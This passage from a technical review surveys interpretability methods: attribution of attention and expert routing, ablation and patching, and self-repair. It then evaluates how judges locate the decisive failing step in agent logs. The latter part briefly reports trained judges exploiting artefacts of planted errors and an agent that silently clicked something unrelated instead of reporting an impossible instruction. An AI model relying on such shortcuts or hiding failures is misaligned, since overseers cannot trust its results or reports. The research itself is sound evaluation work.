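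The method explains scores, but a weight also depends on the competing scores. In the colour example, "red" has a score of 2.08 and a weight of 0.8. If "blue" had a score of 4.16, the weight on "red" would be only 0.11, although the explanation of the score for "red" would be the same. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores at every position, but they cannot automatically identify which competitors mattered. They also gave up the linear treatment of MLPs to keep track of individual heads, so some of their attributions may hold only very close to the recorded input.

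Franco and Crovella (2025) address the same question in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. They identify low-dimensional features that components write into tokens and that attention heads later read to determine where to attend.

### When the router changes experts

Attention weights change smoothly, so a gradient gives at least a rough estimate of the effect of changing them. A gradient doesn't give such an estimate for a mixture-of-experts router, because the router switches abruptly from one expert to another.

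In a hypothetical layer, the router gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, selects the two with the highest scores, and applies the softmax only to those two. The first three experts would output 1, 1 and −5, so the layer outputs 1. Raising the third expert's score from 0 to 0.99 does not change the output, and the gradient with respect to that score is zero. At 1.01, the third expert replaces the second and the output falls to −0.63. The selection has a gradient of zero everywhere except at a tie, where the gradient is undefined.

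If the softmax covers all four experts, the third expert's score does have a gradient, because raising it reduces the weights of the selected experts. But that gradient does not depend on the −5 the third expert would have supplied.

Lasy and colleagues get around this by attributing a different quantity, the routing margin. For expert $i$, it is

$$m_i(x) = h_i(x) - \tau_i(x)$$

where $h_i$ is the expert's score and $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. In the example, the margins are 2, 1, −1 and −2. A positive margin means that the router selects the expert, and the size of the margin shows how close that decision was. Unlike the selection itself, the margin changes whenever the scores move apart or together.

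They then estimate how much a sparse autoencoder feature $f$, with activation $z_f$ and direction $d_f$, contributes to the margin:

$$c_{if} = z_f\, d_f^\top \nabla_x m_i(x)$$

Removing the feature should lower the margin by about $c_{if}$, but this prediction can be wrong if a different expert becomes the main competitor. Suppose a feature adds 0.5 to the second expert's score, subtracts 1.8 from the fourth's, and doesn't affect the others. Removing it would lower the second expert's score to 0.5 and raise the fourth's to 0.8, so the router would select the fourth expert instead of the second. The formula predicts that the second expert's margin would fall from 1 to 0.5, leaving that expert selected. Lasy and colleagues mention this limitation in a footnote, along with errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction.

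In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, features chosen by this method predicted routing better than features chosen by two simpler methods. The comparison did not test the effect of removing those features. The researchers also found that routing usually depends on many features at once. At layer 20, a classifier that used one active feature per token predicted the selected experts with an F1 score of 0.28, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 for a classifier that used 128. Even with a good attribution, there may therefore be no single feature responsible for a bad selection.

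Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, divide the router's scores among earlier components instead of features. The router's input is a sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of earlier layers, rescaled by normalisation. If we hold the normalisation factor at its recorded value, the score of expert $n$ is

$$h_n = g_n \cdot \tilde{x}_0 + \sum_{c} g_n \cdot \tilde{a}_c + \sum_{c} g_n \cdot \tilde{m}_c$$

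where $g_n$ is the router's weight vector for that expert, and $\tilde{x}_0$, $\tilde{a}_c$ and $\tilde{m}_c$ are the rescaled embedding, attention outputs and MoE outputs. The outputs can be split further into individual heads and experts.

A component that adds the same amount to every expert's score can't affect which experts are selected, so Li and colleagues measure a component's influence by how much its contributions vary across experts. This is a sensible first measure, but it doesn't show whether the selection was close. A component could add a lot to the score of an expert that was already far ahead, producing a high variance without changing which experts ran.

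They checked the measure in OLMoE by removing the score contributions of each expert in one early layer. One expert, M1E9, had by far the largest effect on the ranking of selected experts in three later layers. A further ablation showed that M1E9 controls whether another influential expert, M4E14, becomes active, and that the two strongly influence later routers only when both are present. The decomposition explains one routing decision with all earlier ones held fixed, so it counts M4E14's own contribution to a later router's scores but not M1E9's effect on whether M4E14 runs.

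### What a single pass can recover

Despite these problems, one recorded pass can recover much of a network's structure. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that uses no gradients or interventions. It holds attention weights and MLP activations at their recorded values, but it also passes credit back to the components that produced the attention scores. It splits the credit at each head equally among the query, key and value. In the colour example, "first" would receive roughly a third of the credit through the query. That share comes from the chosen split, not from a measurement, and removing "first" eliminated the whole output.

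Chen and colleagues checked UNPACK's scores for connections between components by knocking out components in five Pythia language models. They summed each component's scores over 1,000 sentences, then removed that component's output from the inputs to all later attention heads or all later MLPs. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the scores and the rise in perplexity averaged between 0.72 and 0.96. They tested only five components per layer and chose them to cover a wide range of scores, which tends to raise such correlations. The test measured average importance over many sentences, so a high score could still be misleading about one wrong answer.

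The credit assigned to individual input tokens was tested by erasing words in order of credit and measuring how quickly the probability of the model's prediction fell. The gap between erasing the highest-credit words first and the lowest-credit words first was 0.085 for UNPACK and about zero for a random order. Another method, Information Flow Routes, scored 0.084, although its token scores don't depend on which predicted word is being explained. Doing well on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method can explain why the model chose one word over another.

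The most impressive result comes from indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "Alice and Bob visited a shop, and Bob handed a drink to", which the model has to complete with the name that has appeared only once, "Alice". Earlier researchers had found a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small. They used path patching, which replaces what one component sends to another with its value from a different prompt. Some heads in the circuit detect the repeated name, and others, called name movers, copy a name to the output. S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries so that the name movers avoid the repeated name.

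Over 100 prompts, UNPACK ranked the S-inhibition heads first among the query inputs to the name movers, and they appeared in every case. Among the key inputs, their median rank was 10 and they appeared in only 48% of cases. The other known connections appeared in at least 95% of cases, with median ranks of 3 or better. UNPACK correctly identified which heads were connected and whether the connection ran through queries, keys or values. But Chen and colleagues started each search from a head that path patching had already identified, so these results don't show that UNPACK could have found the circuit by itself.

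The same task allows a comparison with CP-LRP, a method that treats the attention pattern as fixed and gives it no credit. The second "Bob" should get less credit for predicting "Bob" than a name would get for predicting itself in a prompt without repetition, because the repetition triggers suppression. On a normalised scale where 1 means that suppression removes all the credit due to copying, CP-LRP scored 0.67 and UNPACK scored 1.09. AttnLRP, which passes credit through the softmax, scored 0.89. Chen and colleagues point out that there is no correct value to compare these scores with. CP-LRP probably detects as much suppression as it does because the recorded weights already reflect the name movers' reduced attention to "Bob".

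Chen and colleagues left the first layer, layer 0, out of the circuit rankings because its components receive high credit whether or not the task is present. They found this by comparing the original prompts with similar ones in which no name repeats. In layers 2 to 6, the known circuit components appeared in the results 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the new prompts, while the frequency of layer 0 components hardly changed. With the original prompts alone, the researchers couldn't use credit to distinguish a component that responded to the repeated name from one that contributed the same thing to every sentence. For a second task, comparing numbers, they had no matched prompts that would separate these two kinds of component.

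## Interventions that measure a component's effect, and where they fail

To check the credit calculated for a component from a recorded run, an experimenter has to change the component and rerun the rest of the network. They must choose what value to substitute and which other parts of the network may react. Different choices can give very different effects for the same component on the same prompt, and more than one of those effects can be correct.

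### What to put in a component's place

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a sample of text. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt, usually an unrelated one. The result depends on which prompt supplied the replacement, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, repeated each resample ablation with values from 15 other prompts.

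Activation patching also replaces a component's activation with one from another run, but that run uses a prompt that differs from the original in one chosen respect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses the prompts "The manager" and "The managers". An experimenter stores a component's activation on "The managers", inserts it into a run on "The manager", and measures how far the model's prediction shifts from "is" towards "are". The patch preserves whatever the component computes identically for both prompts, whereas an ablation removes that too. A component that the model needs for every sentence could therefore have a large effect when ablated and none when patched.

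Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used both interventions to study how the language model Pythia-1B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Their prompts come in pairs, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Let $G$ be the log-probability of the verb that fits the original prompt minus that of the verb that fits its partner, averaged over many pairs. They define a component's necessity and sufficiency as

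$$\text{Nec} = \frac{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G_{\text{original}}}, \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{patched}}}{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{partner}}}$$

Necessity is the share of the model's preference, $G$, that mean ablation removes. Sufficiency is how far patching moves $G$ towards its value on the partner prompt, as a share of the full difference. $G$ was 3.48 on the original prompts and −3.48 on their partners. Ablating one attention head in layer 13 lowered it to 1.15, a necessity of 67%. Patching the same head lowered it to −1.25, so the model preferred the wrong verb on average, and the sufficiency was 68%.

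### Total and direct effects

All these interventions let everything downstream react, so they measure total effects. To measure a direct effect, the experimenter also holds the other components at their recorded values. McGrath and colleagues define the two as

$$\text{TE} = Y(u \mid do(Z = z')) - Y(u)$$

$$\text{DE} = Y(u \mid do(Z = z',\ M = m(u))) - Y(u)$$

$u$ is the prompt, $Y$ is the outcome, $Z$ is the component and $z'$ is its new value. $M$ stands for all the other components, and $m(u)$ for their values in the recorded run.

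A transformer normalises the running total of its components' outputs and converts it into logits, the raw scores for the possible next tokens. If we hold the other components' outputs and the normalisation factor fixed, a component's direct effect on a logit is the change in its own term in that sum. We can calculate the direct effect of zeroing a component from a stored trace and the output weights, without running the model again. But this calculation leaves out most of what early components do. An attention head that acts only at an earlier position has no direct effect on the next token, even if the answer depends on it, because another head has to carry its information to the last position.

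### Isolating one route

An experimenter can also hold some downstream components fixed and let the others react. Path patching does this by changing only one of a component's connections. Yao and colleagues use a similar method to find out which attention heads carry a neuron's effect. They patch neuron $n$ and measure its sufficiency, then patch it again while holding what head $h$ carries from that position at its original value. The difference is the neuron's routed sufficiency through that head:

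$$\text{RSuff}_{n \to h} = \text{Suff}(n) - \text{Suff}(n;\ \text{block}(h))$$

For a neuron downstream of the head, they patch the head and restore the neuron to its original activation:

$$\text{RSuff}_{h \to n} = \text{Suff}(h) - \text{Suff}(h;\ \text{restore}(n))$$

If patching a neuron moved the model 10% of the way to its behaviour on the partner prompt, but only 3% with the head blocked, 7 of those 10 percentage points would depend on that head. Yao and colleagues applied the measure at several stages of training. The most important neurons acted mainly through a head in layer 15 early on and through the layer 13 head at the end, though the model's accuracy changed little in between. An attribution made for one version of a model may therefore be wrong for a later version that behaves similarly.

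A head may carry a signal even if its routed sufficiency is low, because another head may carry the same signal when the first is blocked. Yao and colleagues block both heads at once to test whether a neuron uses either route.

Some interventions change a routing decision instead of a component's output. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes one that replaces a head's attention weights with equal weights on the current position and all earlier ones. The head still moves information, but the content of the text no longer determines where it comes from. Other interventions force the router to use a particular expert or mask one of the sources it could use. Masking a source frees the weight it would have received, and the experimenter has to decide where that weight goes.

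### Three answers for one expert

Suppose a mixture-of-experts router gives three experts probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. It selects the top two and rescales their weights to add up to 1, which makes them 0.6 and 0.4. The three experts would output 2, 1 and 1.9, so the layer's output is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6$. The table shows what happens when we remove one of the two selected experts under three rules.

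| Rule | Output without expert 1 | Change | Output without expert 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the expert's output to zero | 0.40 | −1.20 | 1.20 | −0.40 |
| Give all the weight to the other selected expert | 1.00 | −0.60 | 2.00 | +0.40 |
| Let the router select expert 3 instead | 1.41 | −0.19 | 1.96 | +0.36 |

The first rule measures how much of the recorded output came from the expert. The second shows what the layer would output if the expert were unavailable and its weight were shared among the other selected experts. The third shows what the layer would output at this token if the expert had been deleted from the model. Each rule correctly answers a different question, but someone could use the results to claim that expert 1 was responsible for either 75% or 12% of the output.

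For expert 2, even the direction of the effect changes. It adds 0.4 to the output, but replacing it raises the weighted average because its own output of 1 is lower than either alternative's. A claim that an expert "raised" or "lowered" a result is therefore incomplete without specifying what would have taken its place.

### When later components compensate

An ablation removes a component's direct contribution and can also disrupt later components or cause them to compensate. When they compensate, the ablation's total effect can be smaller than the component's direct effect. McGrath and colleagues found this for most prompts and layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. When they ablated an attention layer while the model was recalling a fact, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the score of the model's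 top choice, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers called this the Hydra effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that ablating the head raised the logit. Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation, even if no other component changes its output. This step divides the running total by a measure of its length, which removing a head usually reduces, so the remaining contributions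 are scaled up. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair.

A newer method measures each part of the repair separately. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied indirect object identification, in which the model has to choose the unrepeated name. They ablated heads that retrieve this name and measured the margin between its logit and that of the repeated name. The fall in the margin, $H$, is

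$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution that the ablation removes. $R$ comes from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict, but lower it less after the ablation. $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. When the researchers ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from reduced suppression and 0.51 from the other components.

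Similar compensation occurred when heads were damaged rather than removed. Storing the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision reduced those heads' direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54. The rounding method was deliberately poor, so this result is weak evidence about how well compression works in practice.

The available remedy is to hold downstream components at their pre-ablation values. Gupta and colleagues did this for the heads that had compensated most, which they call backup heads, and then for the suppression heads as well. The table gives their results, in logits, for three of the six Pythia models they tested.

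| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Ablation alone makes the retrieval heads in the smallest model look slightly harmful. Holding both kinds of head at their earlier values reveals most of the contribution that ablation misses. The larger models compensated less, so a test on a small model may be a poor guide to a large one.

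In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, however, when the researchers held both kinds of head fixed, the fall was twice the contribution removed. That fall can't be the retrieval heads' direct effect, because the rest of the network could still react, including to the fixed values. Holding a few components fixed shows how much their reactions changed the result, but measuring the direct effect requires fixing every component that could react.

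When the researchers also cut only the connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads, the backup heads' contributions barely changed or fell slightly. This suggests that the backup heads probably respond to changes that reach them through other components. An ordinary ablation could not have shown this.

Compensation need not mean that a network detects damage and responds to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were already opposing the removed signal, and that an ablation merely ends this opposition. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, they varied the signal from one or two important neurons and measured how the contribution of later parts changed. Within the normal range of the signal, they describe the contribution of part $r$ as

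$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, from 1 for its original value to −1 for its value on the opposite statement. Of the 81 parts they tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and for 52 of these it was negative. As the signal weakens, a part with a negative slope opposes the answer less and may eventually support it, without ever switching into a different mode.

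There is evidence of such opposition in ordinary runs too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between neighbouring layers' outputs. GPT-2 shows self-repair but not this pattern, so layer-by-layer correction can't fully explain self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues' account may not fully explain it either, because they tested a single task and selected parts whose output weights were related to truth or falsity.

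To know whether repairing a component would have changed the answer, we need its total effect, even when compensation makes that effect small. The direct effect better describes what the component contributed in the recorded run. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether responsibility belongs to the layer that produced the effect in the intact network or to the components that would have replaced it.

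### Redundant causes and broken chains

Compensation is one of several ways a single ablation can miss a cause. Mueller borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, the bottle still breaks when one throw is prevented, as with the $A$ OR $B$ rule. If Suzy's rock hits first, Billy's plays no part, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Backup heads resemble Billy's rock in this second case.

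In a network, the effect may be small rather than absent. Suppose two neurons each add 0.9 to a third, whose activation cannot exceed 1. Removing either neuron lowers the activation from 1 to 0.9, and removing both lowers it to 0. The separate effects add up to only 0.2, although the two neurons together produce the whole activation. A search that tests each neuron separately and ignores effects below 0.15 would discard both.

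Ablating both neurons together reveals the missing effect. To avoid testing every possible group, Mueller suggests a greedy search that removes the most important component, then looks for what matters in the remaining network. This is a reasonable way to find backups, but it may miss two neurons whose separate effects are both tiny. Mueller also recommends the opposite test, switching on inactive components. Here, switching on either neuron alone would raise the activation from 0 to 0.9.

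Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown groups of simultaneous, fully redundant causes in large language models, where the effects of separate causes more often add together. But causes can also interact, as Ahmad and colleagues found in models with two neurons important for judging truth. Small changes to both neurons could affect later parts of the model by more than the sum of their separate effects.

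Even when each link in a causal chain has a measured effect, the first component may not affect the final result. In one of Mueller's examples, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because they ducked, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, head A can strongly affect head B, and head B can strongly affect the answer, while changing A leaves the answer almost unchanged. Finding A's effect on the answer therefore requires intervening on A and measuring the answer, even if both links have been measured well.

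Keeping only components that affect the final answer can leave out earlier components that influence an intermediate one. Researchers had traced how Pythia-70M continues a numbered list and found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but their diagram showed nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's activation as the outcome instead of the next token, and found earlier features that detect individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. If an investigator already suspects an intermediate component, measuring effects on it can show where its error came from.

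### Values the network never meets

Replacing an activation with zero can insert false information instead of removing information. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, so that a value of 2 favours neither. Setting the neuron to 0 in both runs makes both statements look more false than the false one originally did.

Ahmad and colleagues put all such replacements on the same scale. If the activations on a statement and its opposite are $a$ and $a'$, a replacement value $v$ corresponds to

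$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

For the true statement above, setting the neuron to 0 gives $\lambda = -2$, outside the pair's range of −1 to 1. Mean ablation can land even further outside this range. If another pair has activations of 2.6 and 2.4 and the overall mean is 2, mean ablation gives $\lambda = -5$ for the statement with 2.6. The same ablation procedure therefore amounts to a different intervention for each pair.

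Mean ablation can also set a component to a value that never occurs. Mueller describes two neurons whose activations always lie on a circle, so their mean is at the empty centre. Resample ablation avoids this by using a value the component has produced, but that value may not fit with the other activations in that run.

The choice can even change the sign of the result. In the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token. Only the final normalisation could have caused this, because no other component came after the head.

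An ablation may also disrupt more than the experimenter meant to test. When Yao and colleagues mean-ablated the first MLP layer at the subject of the sentence, the model's loss on the verb rose by about 0.82 nats, while ablating the sixth MLP layer in the same way barely changed it. They left the first layer out of their circuit because such general damage is weak evidence about subject-verb agreement.

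If zero, mean and resample ablation all show a similar effect, that effect is less likely to come from one unnatural replacement value. It also helps to compare the ablation with a random change of the same size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this in an image model, using random changes that match an ablation's size and position but are unrelated to what the removed block computed. Compensation in that model depended on the block's content rather than on the size of the disturbance.

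### When a gradient replaces the intervention

Testing components one at a time can take too long. Pythia-1B has 131,072 MLP neurons at each position in the text, and Yao and colleagues needed one or two seconds for each test, so testing every neuron would take at least a day and a half. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects together from gradients. For a component whose activation would change from $a$ to $a'$, the estimate is

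$$\Delta Y \approx (a' - a)\, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}$$

A gradient estimate of a patch's effect is accurate if the outcome changes at a steady rate between the recorded and patched values. It can miss a large effect if the outcome is flat near the recorded value. Suppose an attention head divides its weight between two positions, and the first position's score is 6 higher than the second's. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.9975. If a patch makes the scores equal, that weight falls to 0.5, but the gradient at the recorded scores predicts a fall of only 0.015 because the softmax is almost flat there. The estimate is worst when nearly all of the head's weight is on one position.

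Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the old value and the new one. With enough points, the estimate in this example approaches the true fall of 0.4975. When Yao and colleagues compared an eight-point version with their main gradient method, 44 of the 50 highest-ranked neurons were the same.

They treated gradient scores as hypotheses and tested the highest-ranked neurons with real interventions. Such tests catch neurons with scores that are too high, but miss those with mistakenly low scores because those neurons are never tested. Ablating everything outside the proposed circuit at once can reveal omissions. Yao and colleagues did this and found little effect on agreement. This test could still miss a backup that matters only after the circuit itself has failed.

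### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even careful interventions can support more than one account of how a network works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates.

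They then worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested for it with an interchange intervention, which replaces the activations that supposedly represent one of the algorithm's variables with those from another input. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should change as the algorithm predicts. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the neurons.

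When the researchers increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. These are toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so the counts may not carry over. But the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

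The interchange test becomes even weaker if the function that maps the network to the algorithm can take any mathematical form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can then match any algorithm. They also obtained perfect scores on the test when they matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for choosing the unrepeated name, a task those models could not do. The function was flexible enough to produce the right answers by itself. Allowing only linear functions avoids this result but assumes that the network represents the relevant information linearly.

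Running the same test on an untrained network is therefore a useful control. If the untrained network passes, a trained network's pass is not evidence that it uses the algorithm.

Testing a circuit on new inputs can also rule out some explanations. Yao and colleagues found their circuit of 18 neurons and one head using phrases like "The key to the cabinet", where its necessity was 78% and its sufficiency 83%. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, these were 73% and 82%. The circuit failed when an adverb came just before the verb, so it doesn't explain subject-verb agreement in every sentence.

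XOR has only four input combinations, and every perfect circuit handles all of them correctly, so new inputs do little to distinguish the candidate circuits. Telling them apart requires an intervention inside the full network whose result the candidates predict differently.

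## Whether reading an agent's log finds the step that lost the task

An agent's log is much easier to read than a network's activations because most of it is ordinary text. When a run fails, developers can give the log to a language model, called a judge, and ask where the run went wrong. Who&When, the collection of failed multi-agent runs on which Ge and colleagues tested their spectrum analysis, made this a standard test in 2025. The judge has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step.

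Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, explain how the labels are defined. A step is decisive if replacing the agent's wrong action there with a correct one would have made the rest of the run succeed, and the earliest such step gets the label. Several annotators judged this counterfactual by reading each log and settled their disagreements by discussion. A judge that scores well therefore agrees with the annotators, who may have been wrong about what a correction would have achieved.

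The best result in the original work was about 25% for the 126 runs by automatically generated teams of agents and about 9% for the 58 runs by hand-built teams. Some of the difficulty came from the prompt, since Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-built teams from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and adding a short reminder of the annotators' instructions. According to figures collected in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), the best published results are now 51.6% for the automatically generated teams and 29.3% for the hand-built ones.

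Some newer methods first infer a graph of which steps depended on which, then work backwards from the wrong answer. Suppose the answer at step 50 uses a figure from step 31, which came from a web page opened at step 12. The judge can then set aside the other 47 steps. This helps with long logs only if the graph is right. If the agent chose that page because of a misleading remark at step 7 and never mentioned the remark again, the graph will probably have no edge from step 7, and the search will stop at step 12 and miss the remark.

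### Runs with several decisive steps

Many agents make a plan, try it, and make a new plan if it doesn't work. Such a run fails only if every attempt fails, so correcting the mistake in any one attempt might have been enough. The failure has the same structure as the $A$ AND $B$ rule, where changing either component changes the output. Labelling the earliest mistake as the decisive one is a convention, and later mistakes may be just as decisive.

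Ma and colleagues found this problem when they re-checked the labels of 29 Who&When runs. They considered the labels of 14 runs uncertain, and 9 of those runs contained several attempts. In one, the agents looked for a web page by scrolling, then by using a calendar, and made different mistakes each time. During the calendar attempt, the agent in charge told the browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent didn't report this and clicked on something unrelated, so it is hard to say which agent was at fault.

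In 7 of the 14 uncertain cases, the researchers could see no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answers matched 53% of the labels they considered certain and 7% of the uncertain ones. A low score on Who&When may therefore partly reflect bad labels.

DoVer, a method from Ma and colleagues, tests guesses about which step lost the task by changing that step and rerunning the agents. It splits a log into attempts, starting a new one wherever the agents make a new plan, and prompts a language model to find a mistake in each. It then edits the plan or instruction at that point and runs the agents forward three times. Between 18% and 28% of these reruns succeeded on web research tasks, and 49% did on mathematics problems. Ma and colleagues report that separate interventions could each repair the same failed task, as one would expect if a run has several decisive steps.

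A failed rerun is harder to interpret. On the web tasks, 29–67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the edited instruction. One edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen. The diagnosis could have been correct even though the run failed again.

A run can also have no decisive step if either of two independent mistakes would ruin the result by itself, as under the $A$ OR $B$ rule.

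### Always blaming the last step

A judge can score well without reading the log if the labels tend to mark the same place in it. Naagarajan and Streif tested this on τ-bench, where an agent uses tools to serve a simulated airline or retail customer. The final state of a database determines whether the agent succeeded.

Each failed run was replayed to label its decisive step. The replay tested, at each point in the run, whether the correct actions could still bring the database to the right state. If one of the agent's actions made this impossible, that action was labelled as the decisive step. If no action did, the label went to the point where the agent gave up, usually at or near the end.

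A rule that always names the last step was right for 67%, 88% and 96% of the failures in three sets of runs. It beat every judge tested, mainly because of the convention about giving up. Explaining this convention to one judge raised its accuracy on one of the sets from 41% to 85%. Much of its apparent failure was therefore a disagreement about which step to call decisive.

In a larger set of 596 failures, only 66, or 11%, had a decisive step that replay could verify. Naagarajan and Streif tested the positional rules on 38 failures with verified steps, taken from a different set of runs. The best of three rules (always first, always middle or always last) was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a random guess. Random guessing could do that well only if many of these runs were very short. With so few failures, the 44.2% figure is uncertain by about 16 percentage points either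 way. The last-step rule loses its large advantage in this test, but the result is too imprecise to show much more.

The 11% figure also depends on what counts as decisive. An agent that hands a customer over to a human without changing the reservation has done nothing irreversible, so replay finds no decisive step. But replacing the handover with the correct change might have made the run succeed, which would make the handover decisive under Who&When's definition. In a similar test on coding tasks, 7.6% of failures had a verified step if the reference repair had to pass the tests when applied to the agent's files, compared with 52.4% if the repair only had to be applicable.

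Position is a weaker clue in Who&When itself. Always naming the last step is right for 12% of the hand-built teams' runs, and always naming the first is right for 16% of the others. Always naming the second step is right for 26% of those other runs, slightly above the best result in the original work. The newer system that scores 51.6% there does much better than any of these rules, so it must be using something in the logs besides position.

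### Clues left by planted errors

Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, avoids uncertain labels by planting the errors. It adds an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step to make the agent go wrong, then lets the run continue. The error's location is therefore known, but planting it can leave signs that have nothing to do with how agents normally fail.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for such traces. They trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words, without seeing any other step, so it can't check a claim against earlier events. Two of the agent systems record their reasoning. The classifier found the planted error in 95% of runs from the first and 100% of runs from the second, a text-game agent called ALFAgent. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of the ALFAgent runs.

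ALFAgent's logs contain an even simpler clue. Choosing the last step with any reasoning finds the planted error in 310 of 311 runs (99.7%), because the part of the run resumed after the error has no recorded reasoning.

Xu and Gao then trained two small language models on these labels, and both became almost perfect judges. When the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error, leaving the error where it was, the trained judges lost 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on the labels, lost 4 and 9 points. The trained judges had apparently learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, which wouldn't help them with a real failure.

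Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes planted and natural errors. A word-based classifier that saw one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%. But the classifier was correct on 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was correct on 48.1% and 54.5%. They tied overall because the benchmark contains about twice as many planted errors as natural ones. The two groups also contain different kinds of tasks, so planting may not explain the whole difference.

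### Measuring the chance of success at each step

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared judges' labels with a measurement instead of other labels. They restarted an agent from intermediate points in its own failed runs and counted how often it went on to succeed. If $h_t$ is the history of the run up to step $t$, and $B$ is the total number of steps allowed, the prefix value is

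$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t,\ B - t \text{ steps remaining})$$

The loss at step $t$ is the drop $V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time, and in one failed run its prefix value starts at 0.5 and is 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 after the first, second, third and fourth steps. The drops add up to 0.5, and the third step accounts for 0.3 of that, or 60%.

The main agent used the language model Qwen3.6-27B to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Shen and colleagues studied 47 failed runs and ran 15,576 continuations, about 331 per run. They first ran 8 from each of a series of points, then added more where the value seemed to fall, up to 32 on each side of the largest drop.

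In one run, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. Of 32 continuations from step 5, 9 succeeded. At step 6, the agent searched the code for a different class, which it wrongly thought controlled the spacing, and none of 32 continuations from there succeeded. The search itself did no harm, but the agent had settled on the wrong idea. Three of the four judges blamed step 17, where the agent first stated this idea in full. The fourth blamed step 49, a test run that passed.

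Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop decisive. To measure the drop, they compare the agent's action with what the same agent would typically do at that point, whereas Who&When's definition compares it with a correct action.

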